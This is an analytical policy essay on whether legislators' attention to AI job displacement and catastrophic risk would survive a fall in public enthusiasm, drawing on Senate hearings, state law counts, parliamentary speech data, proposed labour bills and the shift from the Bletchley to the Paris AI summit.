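If companies decide what legislators hear about AI, policy attention could stay high after the public loses interest, or be high without leading to much action on AI's harms. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six AI oversight hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped about 15 hours of testimony by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead because they protect American values.

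Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI might one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but acknowledged that current systems could not. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, repeated these examples, listing curing cancer and helping stop climate change among AI's productive uses, but left out that qualification.

But Leach does not measure influence, and some of the examples show only that senators and executives talked alike. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the genie was out of the bottle, and an executive from Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most AI systems, used the same image at the third. Booker can't have got it from that testimony, though other executives may already have been saying it for months.

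Industry was also less dominant than Leach suggests. Of the 21 witnesses listed, eight were solely from the technology industry and three more were partly from it. The others included professors, media executives, a state election official and former employees with complaints about AI companies. Two witnesses, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the open letter asking for a pause.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. Academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. This shift could be a result of Congress's attention to AI as much as a cause of it, since a committee that starts to worry about chatbots will naturally want to question the companies that make them.

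Companies may also find it harder to change legislators' minds than to get a meeting with them. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. The same information did have an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's staff.

Where industry influences senators, it probably affects what they think they can do more than how much attention they give to AI. Blumenthal told one hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development and compared the industry to a gold rush. He was still paying attention to catastrophic risk, since he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he had ruled out one of the remedies.

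### Counting hearings, bills and laws

The first two rows of this table come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* and the others from Stanford HAI.

| Measure of policy attention | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| State AI bills introduced | 634 (2024) | 1,208 (2025) |
| State AI laws enacted | 99 (2024) | 144 (2025) |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) |
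| Federal regulations related to AI | 1 (2016) | 58 (2025) |

The number of congressional witnesses then settled at a high level, with 102 in 2025. Meanwhile, Pew's surveys show that Americans' excitement about AI fell in 2023 and stayed low, so policymakers' attention evidently did not require public enthusiasm.

This doesn't contradict Premise 1, which refers to salience and perceived power rather than enthusiasm. Both probably rose in 2023, when millions of people first used a chatbot, and the number of witnesses rose sevenfold that year. The premise is harder to reconcile with state legislation in 2025. Legislators introduced almost twice as many AI bills as in the year before, although Pew found the public about as concerned in June 2025 as in August 2024.

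Part of that growth occurred because more legislators were at work in 2025, since the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Legislators also copy bills from one another, and a single popular draft can add a dozen to the count. The number of laws grew by 45% while the number of bills grew by 91%, so the share of bills that became law fell from 16% to 12%.

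Most of the new laws had little to do with either lost jobs or catastrophes. MultiState sorts the 144 as follows:

- 67 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound.
- 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. These include the California and New York laws on frontier models.
- 27 required nothing of anyone, such as a law that sets up a study group.
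- 22 applied only to the government's own use of AI.

Congress shows a similar pattern. Of the 283 witnesses at House hearings on AI between 2017 and 2025, 15 were listed under education and the workforce and 49 under national security and defence. Catastrophic risk had no category of its own, so some of the testimony about it presumably falls under general AI governance, the largest category.

### Why the trackers disagree

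For 2025, MultiState counted 144 state laws on AI, Stanford HAI 150 and Brennen 159. The lists of laws may differ much more than these totals do. Stanford HAI counts a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". It would leave out a law against "digitally altered" pornography that doesn't use the phrase, even if legislators passed it because of AI, but include a long education law that mentions artificial intelligence once. MultiState includes a Connecticut law that allows tests of self-driving vehicles, which another tracker might classify as a transport law.

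Trackers also count different kinds of action. MultiState counts 38 major actions on AI by California over the years, including regulations and executive orders, whereas Stanford HAI counts 62 laws since 2016. Both figures are correct, but a reader who used MultiState's for one year and Stanford HAI's for the next would wrongly see a surge.

Like counts of nuclear hearings, these totals don't show whether the attention favors or restricts the technology. Montana's 2025 law protecting a "right to compute" limits the state's power to restrict AI, and it counts as much as California's law on frontier models. Revoking President Biden's executive order also took up officials' time. This is acceptable for premise 1, which is about attention. But a legislature could devote all of its attention to promoting AI without helping workers who had lost their jobs.

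### GPT-5 and talk of a bubble, August to December 2025

Nearly all of this activity took place while the public was wary of AI or hostile to it. The closest thing to a test of how disappointment affects policy attention began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Many people who followed AI closely had expected more, and over the following months investors and journalists talked more about a bubble. If disappointment reduces policy attention, we would expect fewer hearings, bills and laws by the end of that year.

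Most of the dates below come from Stanford HAI's chronology of 2025. Before the release:

- March 25: Utah enacts rules for mental health chatbots.
- May 8: Altman and other executives testify to the Senate Commerce Committee about competition with China.
- May 19: The Take It Down Act, a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, takes effect with the president's signature.
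- June 22: Texas enacts a broad AI law, after dropping most of its duties for private companies.
- July 1: The Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill.
- July 23: The White House publishes an AI action plan and three executive orders.

After the release:

- September 16: Parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides testify to a Senate subcommittee.
- September 29: California enacts its law on frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill that would make developers submit advanced models for federal testing.
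- October 13: California enacts rules for companion chatbots.
- November 5: Hawley and Senator Mark Warner introduce a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI.
- November 24: An executive order launches the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI.
- December: President Trump signs the order against state AI laws, and New York's governor signs a law on frontier models.

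Policymakers' attention shows no sign of a decline in this episode, and new bills addressed both job displacement and catastrophic risk. But the episode is a weak test. California's and New York's laws on frontier models began as bills months before GPT-5 came out, and New York's legislature had passed its version in June. Finishing a bill takes less effort than starting one, so legislators might have carried on even if they had become disappointed. The two Senate bills were new, but introducing a bill takes a senator little effort.

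At least one senior official drew the conclusion that Leicht feared. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. But Sacks had opposed heavy regulation of AI before the release, so it probably gave him an argument for his view rather than changing it.

The public was hardly disappointed by GPT-5. Few people outside the industry had been waiting for it, and excitement in Pew's surveys the following June was within a point of its earlier level. The disappointment was also short, because Google and Anthropic released much stronger models in November. The episode is therefore evidence of what happens when specialists and investors are disappointed for about three months. A fall in the public's belief in AI that lasted a whole legislative session could have a different effect.

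The laws of early 2026 are slightly better evidence, since legislators drafted many of them while people were talking about a bubble. Brennen's count of 109 laws by July 1 rules out a collapse, though it is still consistent with a modest decline because it covers only half a year and the four legislatures that meet only in odd-numbered years were not in regular session.

Disappointment may have made so little difference because much of the autumn's legislative activity, both hearings and laws, concerned teenagers who had become attached to chatbots. A chatbot can harm a lonely fifteen-year-old even if it is no more capable than last year's model, and parents who testify about that harm will get senators' attention regardless of AI companies' share prices.

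### Strong opinions and low salience

McGuire calls AI policy a total nonfactor in the 2024 presidential election, yet states enacted 99 AI laws that year. Either policymakers' attention to AI does not follow the public's, or the usual measure of public attention is incomplete.

Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list of answers. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* reports that in February 2026, 29% named government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation. Only 10% had named immigration in January, so the share naming an issue can double within a month.

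The question may also miss some concern about AI. A call-centre worker who expects a chatbot to replace her might answer "jobs" or "the economy", and the results wouldn't show that she had AI in mind. Someone who fears a catastrophe has no similarly familiar category to name instead. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who named an economic problem rose from 24% in October 2025 to 38% in August 2026. Most of them were probably thinking of prices, but some very likely were thinking of AI.

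AI did better in AP-NORC's October question about voting but was still far from the top. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that days before the congressional elections, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a higher rating for AI among Democrats would not by itself show that AI had become a Democratic cause.

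Data centres were nevertheless prominent in several major races. A voter in a town where a company wants to build one has a specific decision to be angry about, a local official to blame and perhaps a higher electricity bill. National polls average her answer with those of thousands of people who live nowhere near a data centre. Legislators can act before that average changes, and a prudent one may do so because the issue could become salient before the next election.

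A bill without determined opponents, such as one against pornographic deepfakes, can pass even when the public pays little attention to the issue. But a bill that makes employers compensate the workers they replace, or one that requires a licence to train a very capable model, has wealthy opponents. Its sponsors would need many more voters to care, and a loss of public interest in AI would hurt its chances much more.

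## What keeps job displacement on the policy agenda

People can lose their jobs to AI whether or not the public likes it, so premise 3 looks weak for job displacement. Layoffs, employment figures and trade unions could all keep legislators' attention on the issue after most voters have stopped thinking about AI. But for that to happen, legislators must also connect the job losses with AI and think they can do something about them.

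### What parliaments say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words about AI, automation and algorithms in each country's languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model to select the speeches that concerned work, which left 5,317. Of these, 3,076 tied the technology directly to matters such as jobs, wages or control over workers. The others made a looser connection, for instance through productivity.

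The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. It was not given the speaker's party. Its labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's on 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement fell to 85.8% on 190 speeches that the researchers chose partly because they were difficult.

| Response | Share of mentions (%) | Example |
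|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2 | Helping firms adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8 | Limits on surveillance at work |
| Training | 20.6 | Courses for employees |
| Compensation | 2.3 | Unemployment insurance |

Compensation received only 125 mentions in more than three years, even though the category includes basic income and shorter working hours. Much of the regulation also had little to do with lost jobs. Its largest topic, at 36.1%, was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of regulation, or about 6% of all responses (0.272 × 21.8%). Adding compensation and the 45.6% of training mentions that concerned retraining employees brings the total to about 18%, so most talk about AI and work is not about helping people who may lose their jobs.

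To compare party families, Chueri and Törnberg modelled the probability *p* that a speech contains a given frame:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + year + party family + country + party

The country term matters because politicians of every party may be gloomier about AI in Spain than in Canada. Among speeches with a clear view, roughly nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in 80–86% of such speeches and threats in about a third. (A speech could mention both.) Greens mentioned threats more often than opportunities, and social democrats mentioned the two about equally often.

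The radical right's optimism about AI is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. But these parties mostly talked about national competitiveness. Parties in government were also somewhat more optimistic than parties in opposition, so a politician may stop warning about lost jobs after winning an election, even if voters are just as worried.

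### If parliaments talked less about AI

AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, while the proportion of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all speeches that were about AI and work. The last column of the table shows what that combined share would be if AI's share fell back to its 2023 level and the proportion about work stayed at its 2026 level.

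| | 2023 | Early 2026 | After a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeches, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% | 1.06% |
| Proportion of AI speeches about work | 18.0% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| AI-and-work speeches, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% | 0.36% |

Speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about one in 520 (0.19%) in 2023 to one in 175. After the hypothetical fall, they would still be nearly twice as common as in 2023. They would return to their 2023 level only if speeches about AI in general dropped to about 0.56% of the total, roughly half their 2023 share.

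The calculation assumes that politicians who kept talking about AI would still devote a third of those speeches to work. If the proportion fell halfway back, to 25.9%, the result would be 0.27%. The proportion might fall further if people became disappointed with AI, because ministers who no longer expect AI to raise productivity have less reason to promise money for it. Such promises make up most of what politicians propose. Hostility to AI might have the opposite effect by giving the radical left's warnings a larger audience.

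The figures for AI also include speeches about automation and algorithms, and a few long debates could distort the results for a period of only four months. 0.57% of speeches is still a very small share. But the trend is evidence that politicians don't talk about jobs only because of general excitement about AI, since talk about AI and work grew much faster than talk about AI overall.

### Supports that do not need enthusiasm

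When a company lays off staff and cites AI as the reason, the workers can complain to their representatives and local reporters can cover the layoffs, whether or not any of them likes AI. But this depends on the employer naming AI as the cause, and employers can have reasons to exaggerate or hide its role.

The US government publishes the unemployment rate every month, and will continue to do so even if public enthusiasm for AI fades. However, the rate doesn't show why people are out of work, and a low rate can make people stop worrying about job displacement, as it did in the automation debate of the 1960s.

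Trade unions can make the missing connection between lost jobs and AI. Garekar (2026) reports in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wants guarantees that employers will not use AI to lay people off or cut their pay. It also wants to ban automated decisions on hiring, firing and discipline. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers are among the supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

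Unions also bargain over AI directly, so their officials have to keep up with it between elections. In one arbitration case, a journalists' union forced the owner of Politico to shut down two AI tools that had published reports full of errors. A union can win such a case when AI works badly, so it would still have some arguments if people became disappointed with AI. But unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce at risk, as Garekar points out, and technology companies are major political donors.

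The public also expects AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, McClain and Park found that 71% of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expected more. Among adults under 30, the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Excitement about AI barely changed over those two years, so this expectation evidently does not depend on enthusiasm. But it does depend on people believing that AI is powerful enough to replace workers, so if AI disappoints them, the expectation is less likely to keep job displacement on the policy agenda than the unemployment rate or a union is.

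### The job market in 2026

AI has not yet caused much job displacement that could help keep the issue on the policy agenda. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported in October that AI had not caused major displacement and that job cuts connected with it were mostly in technology. Garekar says that more than 115,000 American jobs were lost to AI in 2026 by early June, but doesn't explain who counted them or how. Even if that figure is right, it is small compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

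At a Senate subcommittee hearing in July, the economist Liya Palagashvili said that data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI fit slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before companies released the major generative models, in which case AI can't have caused all of it. Other witnesses expected AI to change more jobs than it eliminated. One of them, Justin Heck, warned that companies might automate the tasks through which junior employees learn to become managers.

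The figures could change a lot in a year or two, since AI is improving quickly and many firms have only begun to use it. For now, legislators are responding mainly to job losses they expect.

### Proposals in Congress

Early bills on AI and the labour market were mostly meant to find out what was happening. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six between March 2025 and March 2026, aimed mainly at collecting better data and supporting training. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* summarises several of them, including the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would authorise $53.5 million for research, surveys and forecasts.

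Proposals to tax AI and compensate workers became more prominent in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported in June that some progressives wanted to tax data centres' energy use or AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes his bill, which would tax large AI companies to create jobs in areas such as house building and child care, and raise the tax if unemployment rose. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) sets out a plan to extend unemployment insurance and support displaced workers while they retrain.

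| Proposal | Date | Main provisions for workers | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley, Warner) | November 2025 | Quarterly reports by employers on layoffs, hiring and unfilled posts linked to AI | In a Senate committee |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (Banks, Hickenlooper) | December 2025 | A research hub, better forecasts, and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
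| AI Workforce Training Act (Gottheimer) | By March 2026 | Tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee trained | In a House committee |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | June 2026 | Rules on layoffs and monitoring of the labour market, within a broad AI bill | Discussion draft |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | June 2026 | One-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, to share their wealth with the public | Announced |
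| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | August 2026 | Tax on large AI companies to pay for jobs | Introduced in the House |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | September 2026 | Tax on large technology companies to pay for training and support | Introduced in the Senate |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | October 2026 | Longer and broader unemployment benefits, and income during retraining | Draft text |

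Chueri and Törnberg's data end in April 2026, just before this turn toward compensation, so their 2.3% figure for compensation may already be too low for the United States. But the new proposals fit their finding that the little support for compensation comes almost entirely from the left. Kelly, Casar and Wyden are Democrats and Sanders is an independent allied with them, while Republicans have co-sponsored bills to collect data. Many recent proposals still rely on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

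The bills don't yet keep attention on job displacement as a statute would. A research hub has no staff until it is funded, and senators can let a draft lapse without voting against it. Advocates can keep up the pressure in the meantime. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank allied with labour, complained in a statement on AI and workers that the Senate had not considered comprehensive AI legislation almost two years after a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for it.

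Wyden's bill was also unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee, as Blake noted. That obstacle will shrink in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. But jobs are not prominent in their plans. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) lists bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. Senator Chuck Schumer, the expected majority leader, co-sponsored Wyden's bill in October, and two days after the election he named protection from higher energy costs as one of his priorities. President Trump could veto any of these bills.

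A law could make help for workers less dependent on politicians' attention. Under Wyden's bill, workers could receive benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, without another vote in Congress. That threshold is high, about equal to the average rate in 1975. Displacement that kept young people out of office jobs but barely moved the national rate would not trigger the extension.

### Whether politicians will run out of proposals

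In *AI & Jobs*, an essay written before most of these bills, Leicht considers the possibility that politicians might drop the issue because they have nothing workable to propose. Leicht thinks job loss is easier to explain to voters than other effects of advanced AI, because people remember what earlier automation and globalisation did to industrial towns. Both parties may also see an advantage in the issue. Democrats can blame Republicans' allies in Silicon Valley, while Republicans can present themselves as defenders of American jobs against global trends.

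The difficulty, Leicht argues, is what to do next. A proposal has to address the problem and also be something that a mainstream politician would gladly introduce the next day. Leicht finds four popular ideas wanting:

- Universal basic income would give people money but not the bargaining power that comes from being needed at work, and most Americans opposed it in 2020.
- Universal basic compute would give everyone a share of computing power, which few voters want.
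- Steering companies toward AI that assists workers would mean working against strong commercial incentives to build autonomous agents.
- Legal barriers to using AI would slow its adoption for a time, but competition would wear them down.

Without good proposals on job displacement, politicians may lose interest in the issue or adopt bad proposals. Leicht expects them to adopt bad ones, because the issue has too much political energy behind it to fade.

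This forecast about attention has mostly held since then, as politicians have stayed interested and the number of proposals has grown. Several adapt existing programmes, as Leicht predicted. Wyden's bill, for example, builds on an earlier plan to reform unemployment insurance. Such programmes can still be useful, because people who lose their jobs need income whether the cause is software or a recession. GovAI names stronger unemployment insurance as something that the earlier bills lacked.

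Mainstream politicians now have bills to introduce, and the leader of the Senate Democrats has co-sponsored one. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by Equitable Growth in November 2026, adds more proposals. It is less clear whether the proposals would work. GovAI doubts that employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or that training schemes could grow fast enough if many people lost their jobs at once. If Congress passed a weak training bill, members might feel they had dealt with the problem and turn to something else.

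### Job losses too slow to notice

Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives another reason why attention might not last. Leicht argues that job displacement may never produce the shocking event that many people who work on AI policy expect to make their proposals popular. Consulting and software firms could hire slightly fewer people each year. No month would be bad enough to make headlines, and no town would empty as mining towns did. By the time enough people had lost out to form a political force, it would be too late for the policies that might have protected them.

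The evidence of slower hiring fits this account well. A graduate who applies for sixty jobs and gets none has no redundancy letter to show a reporter, and may never learn whether AI was the reason. A law that required companies to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs would not count her. The Hawley and Warner bill would come closer to counting her, since it would also require employers to report jobs they left unfilled because of AI.

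Members of Congress proposed bills on job displacement without a crisis and while unemployment was fairly low, so fear of future job losses was evidently enough to prompt them. That fear may not be enough to pass a bill, because a senator asked to tax some of the country's richest companies can reply that the losses have not happened yet. Slow displacement is therefore more likely to stop bills from passing than to end discussion of the issue.

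A sudden wave of layoffs would draw attention to job displacement but might change whom politicians listen to. Leicht expects them to call on unions and employers rather than specialists in frontier AI. This could help displaced workers, because unions know how to get a benefits bill through a legislature. But Congress could also end up preparing only for that wave of layoffs, and not for later models that could do far more of the work.

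### The argument that the real threat is a bubble

Some critics think job displacement already gets too much attention. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy Project's blog, Scherer argues that politicians who fear mass job losses have accepted the industry's own publicity. Senator Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. His staff got that number mainly by asking ChatGPT to assess descriptions of occupations.

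Scherer disputes the prediction of mass displacement, arguing that language models will always make errors because they predict plausible text, whether or not it is true. This makes them unsuitable wherever accuracy matters, and linking them together as agents multiplies the errors. Scherer adds that automation eliminates jobs by raising productivity, which AI has not measurably done. In one 2025 study, AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%, although the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. Companies that blame AI for layoffs are often looking for an excuse, a practice critics call "AI-washing".

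The first two steps don't describe the AI of late 2026 well. Models still make mistakes, but they now solve nearly all the problems on FrontierMath, where a plausible wrong answer gets no credit. Agents can run their code, read the error messages and try again, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The study of programmers tested tools from early 2025, which are old by this field's standards.

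The third step is stronger. Models can do well on tests and still be too costly or unreliable to replace an employee, and the lack of major displacement so far is consistent with Scherer's view. But national productivity is a poor guide to what happens in particular occupations. Suppose an occupation employs 320,000 Americans, about 0.2% of the workforce, and AI lets half of them do all the work. If these workers' output was about average, national output per hour would rise by only 0.1%, too little to notice, while 160,000 people lost their jobs.

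AI-washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes, can distort counts of jobs lost to AI. While investors admire AI, an executive who overhired has a reason to blame it for job cuts. If investors became disappointed in AI, the same executive might blame the economy instead. Reported job losses to AI could then fall sharply even if actual displacement had not changed. Policy attention based on these counts would therefore depend on enthusiasm for AI, even though the counts seem independent of it.

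Scherer warns of a financial crash that could happen even if AI is capable. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500's value. Much of the spending on data centres relies on loans due within a few years. If AI earned money more slowly than investors expected, share prices could collapse and many people could lose their jobs.

AI would not be doing the work of people laid off in a crash, so Congress might well extend their benefits but pay no attention to jobs that AI had taken over. Scherer is right that politicians should prepare for a crash, but that is no reason to stop preparing for displacement, since both could happen.

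### What each kind of fall would do

Disappointment would most weaken the belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs. The 71% would probably shrink, employers would have less reason to attribute their job cuts to AI, and optimistic ministers would talk about it less. Unions would still object to managers imposing bad tools on their members. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, published in In These Times in December 2026, also gives labour's allies on the left the argument that the industry is a disaster for workers "boom or bust". Premise 3 is therefore partly true in this case. Attention to displacement would probably decline, but if a crash raised unemployment, Congress could still pass a bill like Wyden's that helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

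If people became more hostile towards AI, nearly all of these supports would grow stronger. Voters who expect AI to take jobs would have another reason to resent it, and unions would find more allies. Premise 3 is false here, and attention to AI's effects on jobs should rise. The main uncertainty is how much of the anger would go into fights over data centres. Wyden has proposed taxing data centre operators to help pay for assistance to workers, which would give people angry about electricity bills a reason to support help for the unemployed.

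If the public lost interest in AI, unions and the monthly employment figures would probably keep some attention on displacement, but mostly among specialists and a few committed legislators. The United States has no major federal statute on AI and jobs that would require anyone to do more. If Congress created the research hub and the reporting rules before interest faded, officials would keep publishing figures that linked lost jobs to AI, and the issue could return quickly when the numbers got worse. Otherwise, premise 3 would be close to true until unemployment rose, and even then politicians might not connect the rise with AI.

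## What keeps catastrophic risk on the policy agenda

Governments publish monthly unemployment figures, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for catastrophic risk. Until 2026, politicians who worried about that risk relied mostly on experts' forecasts. Premise 3, that nothing else sustains policy attention, is therefore more plausible for catastrophic risk than for job displacement.

### Leicht's argument about a crash

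In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that policy on catastrophic risk could suffer from a crash in AI shares even if AI kept improving:

1. Specialists in frontier AI policy gained credibility by correctly predicting fast progress.
2. To convince policymakers, they kept presenting the most impressive test results and investment figures, and avoided saying anything pessimistic about AI's progress.
3. Investors have made conflicting bets. Some have paid for data centres in the Gulf that would serve the whole world, for example, while others expect every country to build its own.
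4. AI companies depend on governments for permits, favourable rules and contracts. If politicians cool on AI, investors get nervous, and falling share prices then make politicians cooler still.
5. Share prices crash. The leading laboratories keep improving their models, because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years' computing power.
6. Policymakers conclude from the crash that the specialists were wrong about AI.

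Leicht expects at least four consequences:

- The specialists lose credibility. Policymakers keep notes of what people told them and will compare the notes with what happened.
- Policies that promote AI, such as faster permits and subsidies, lose political cover. Environmentalists, copyright holders and unions who lost earlier fights would say the crash had proved them right.
- Proposals to prevent catastrophes lose credibility, since many of them presuppose very fast progress.
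- Anti-AI populism becomes more attractive, because politicians can dismiss serious claims about AI's effects.

Only the damage to the specialists and their safety proposals would reduce attention to catastrophic risk. If pro-AI policies became harder for politicians to defend, data centre construction might slow, reducing the risk itself even if no politician had considered catastrophic risk.

Policymakers who drew the conclusion in the last step would be mistaken. A specialist who said that AI would soon find serious flaws in banks' software made no prediction about share prices. But Leicht thinks that specialists who insisted on this distinction would only remind people of their boldest claims, and advises them to keep a low profile until interest in the subject returns. If they all took this advice, politicians would hear even less about catastrophic risk.

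Nobody has been able to test this argument properly. The disappointment after GPT-5's release in August 2025 was brief, and lawmakers kept working on legislation on frontier models throughout.

### Whether the case for safety depends on the boom

Piper (2024) considered a similar possibility a year earlier, in an essay for the news site Vox. In Piper's version of a bust, the next round of very expensive models falls short, and there are fewer big releases and less coverage for a while. AI would keep improving, but more slowly than its developers had promised.

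Piper argues that the case for AI safety would survive a fall in enthusiasm for AI. There is no good reason to think machines can't reason as well as people, and much faster. Companies will keep trying to build such machines because they would be enormously valuable, and nobody knows how to supervise powerful systems that act on their own. Even Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, tends to tell Piper that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is possible, though he expects it to need a new approach. If a company promises a dangerous system and fails to build it, policymakers should be glad of the extra time.

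This is a good argument that the risk would still exist, but legislators also have to decide what to do first. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance of a dangerous system within five years, and slow progress leads her to lower her estimate to 2%. She then has a sound reason to deal with hospital funding before AI. The crash that Leicht describes would give her no such reason, because the models would be improving as fast as before.

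Piper and Leicht largely agree about what policymakers would do. Piper expects a bust to have a huge effect on attitudes, because many people take "AI safety" to mean the belief that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. When superintelligence didn't arrive, they would say AI safety had been unnecessary. Piper's essay therefore gives policymakers a reason to keep attending to the risk, but it is not evidence that they would do so.

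### From Bletchley to Paris

Attention to catastrophic risk has already declined once since ChatGPT's release, at a time when governments were becoming keener on AI.

In March 2023 the British government planned to leave AI to existing regulators without passing a new law. By the summer Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was organising an international summit on the dangers of frontier models. At Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test the most capable models.

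Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the British government's change of approach to a perceived crisis. The release of prominent models in late 2022 and early 2023 had caused widespread concern about threats to humanity's existence, and the change came once people described AI in those terms. The concern had some basis in what the models could do. Their abilities surprised even some experts, as Cheung (2024) notes in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*.

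Cheung's method emphasises ideas, so it is better at showing how officials described AI than at ruling out other motives. Sunak may also have wanted Britain to lead on something after leaving the European Union. But the episode fits premise 1 fairly well, since AI had suddenly become more salient and more impressive.

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The summit's final statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

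Governments and investors had become more enthusiastic about AI since 2023, although Pew's surveys show that the American public had not. A minister who hopes AI will revive the economy has a reason not to mention extinction while asking AI companies to build in her country. Enthusiasm can therefore push catastrophic risk off the agenda, the opposite of what the claim under test implies.

Elections are a rival explanation, particularly in the United States, where Republicans promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal President Biden's order on AI. They explain less in Britain, where the Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It had introduced no such bill by the Paris summit.

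Competition with China also mattered. DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the summit, and many politicians concluded that the West would lose its lead if it was cautious. But both this competition and the desire for investment overlap with enthusiasm, since governments would be unlikely to race to build a technology they thought useless. The two summits also differed partly because France, as host, chose a broader programme than Britain had.

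Both institutes survived the change in public mood. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, each renaming was a succession. Both institutes shifted their purpose toward national security, and the American one also shifted toward helping industry. They kept staff who knew how to test models, and members of Congress turned to CAISI again in 2026.

### Congress at the start of 2026

Few members of Congress were talking about very advanced AI at the start of 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong in January, lists 21 members, about 4% of Congress, who took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

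The survey cost a few hundred dollars. Anthropic's Claude searched the web for every member's public statements about AI. An OpenAI model then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The person who ran it compared the scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is. Belief in AGI did not follow party lines, but the members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats.

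People can take AGI seriously without worrying about a catastrophe. Seven of the 21 worried only or mainly about losing a race to China, which could lead them to oppose restrictions on American labs. The other 14 had at least some interest in safety, though for some it was slight or uncertain.

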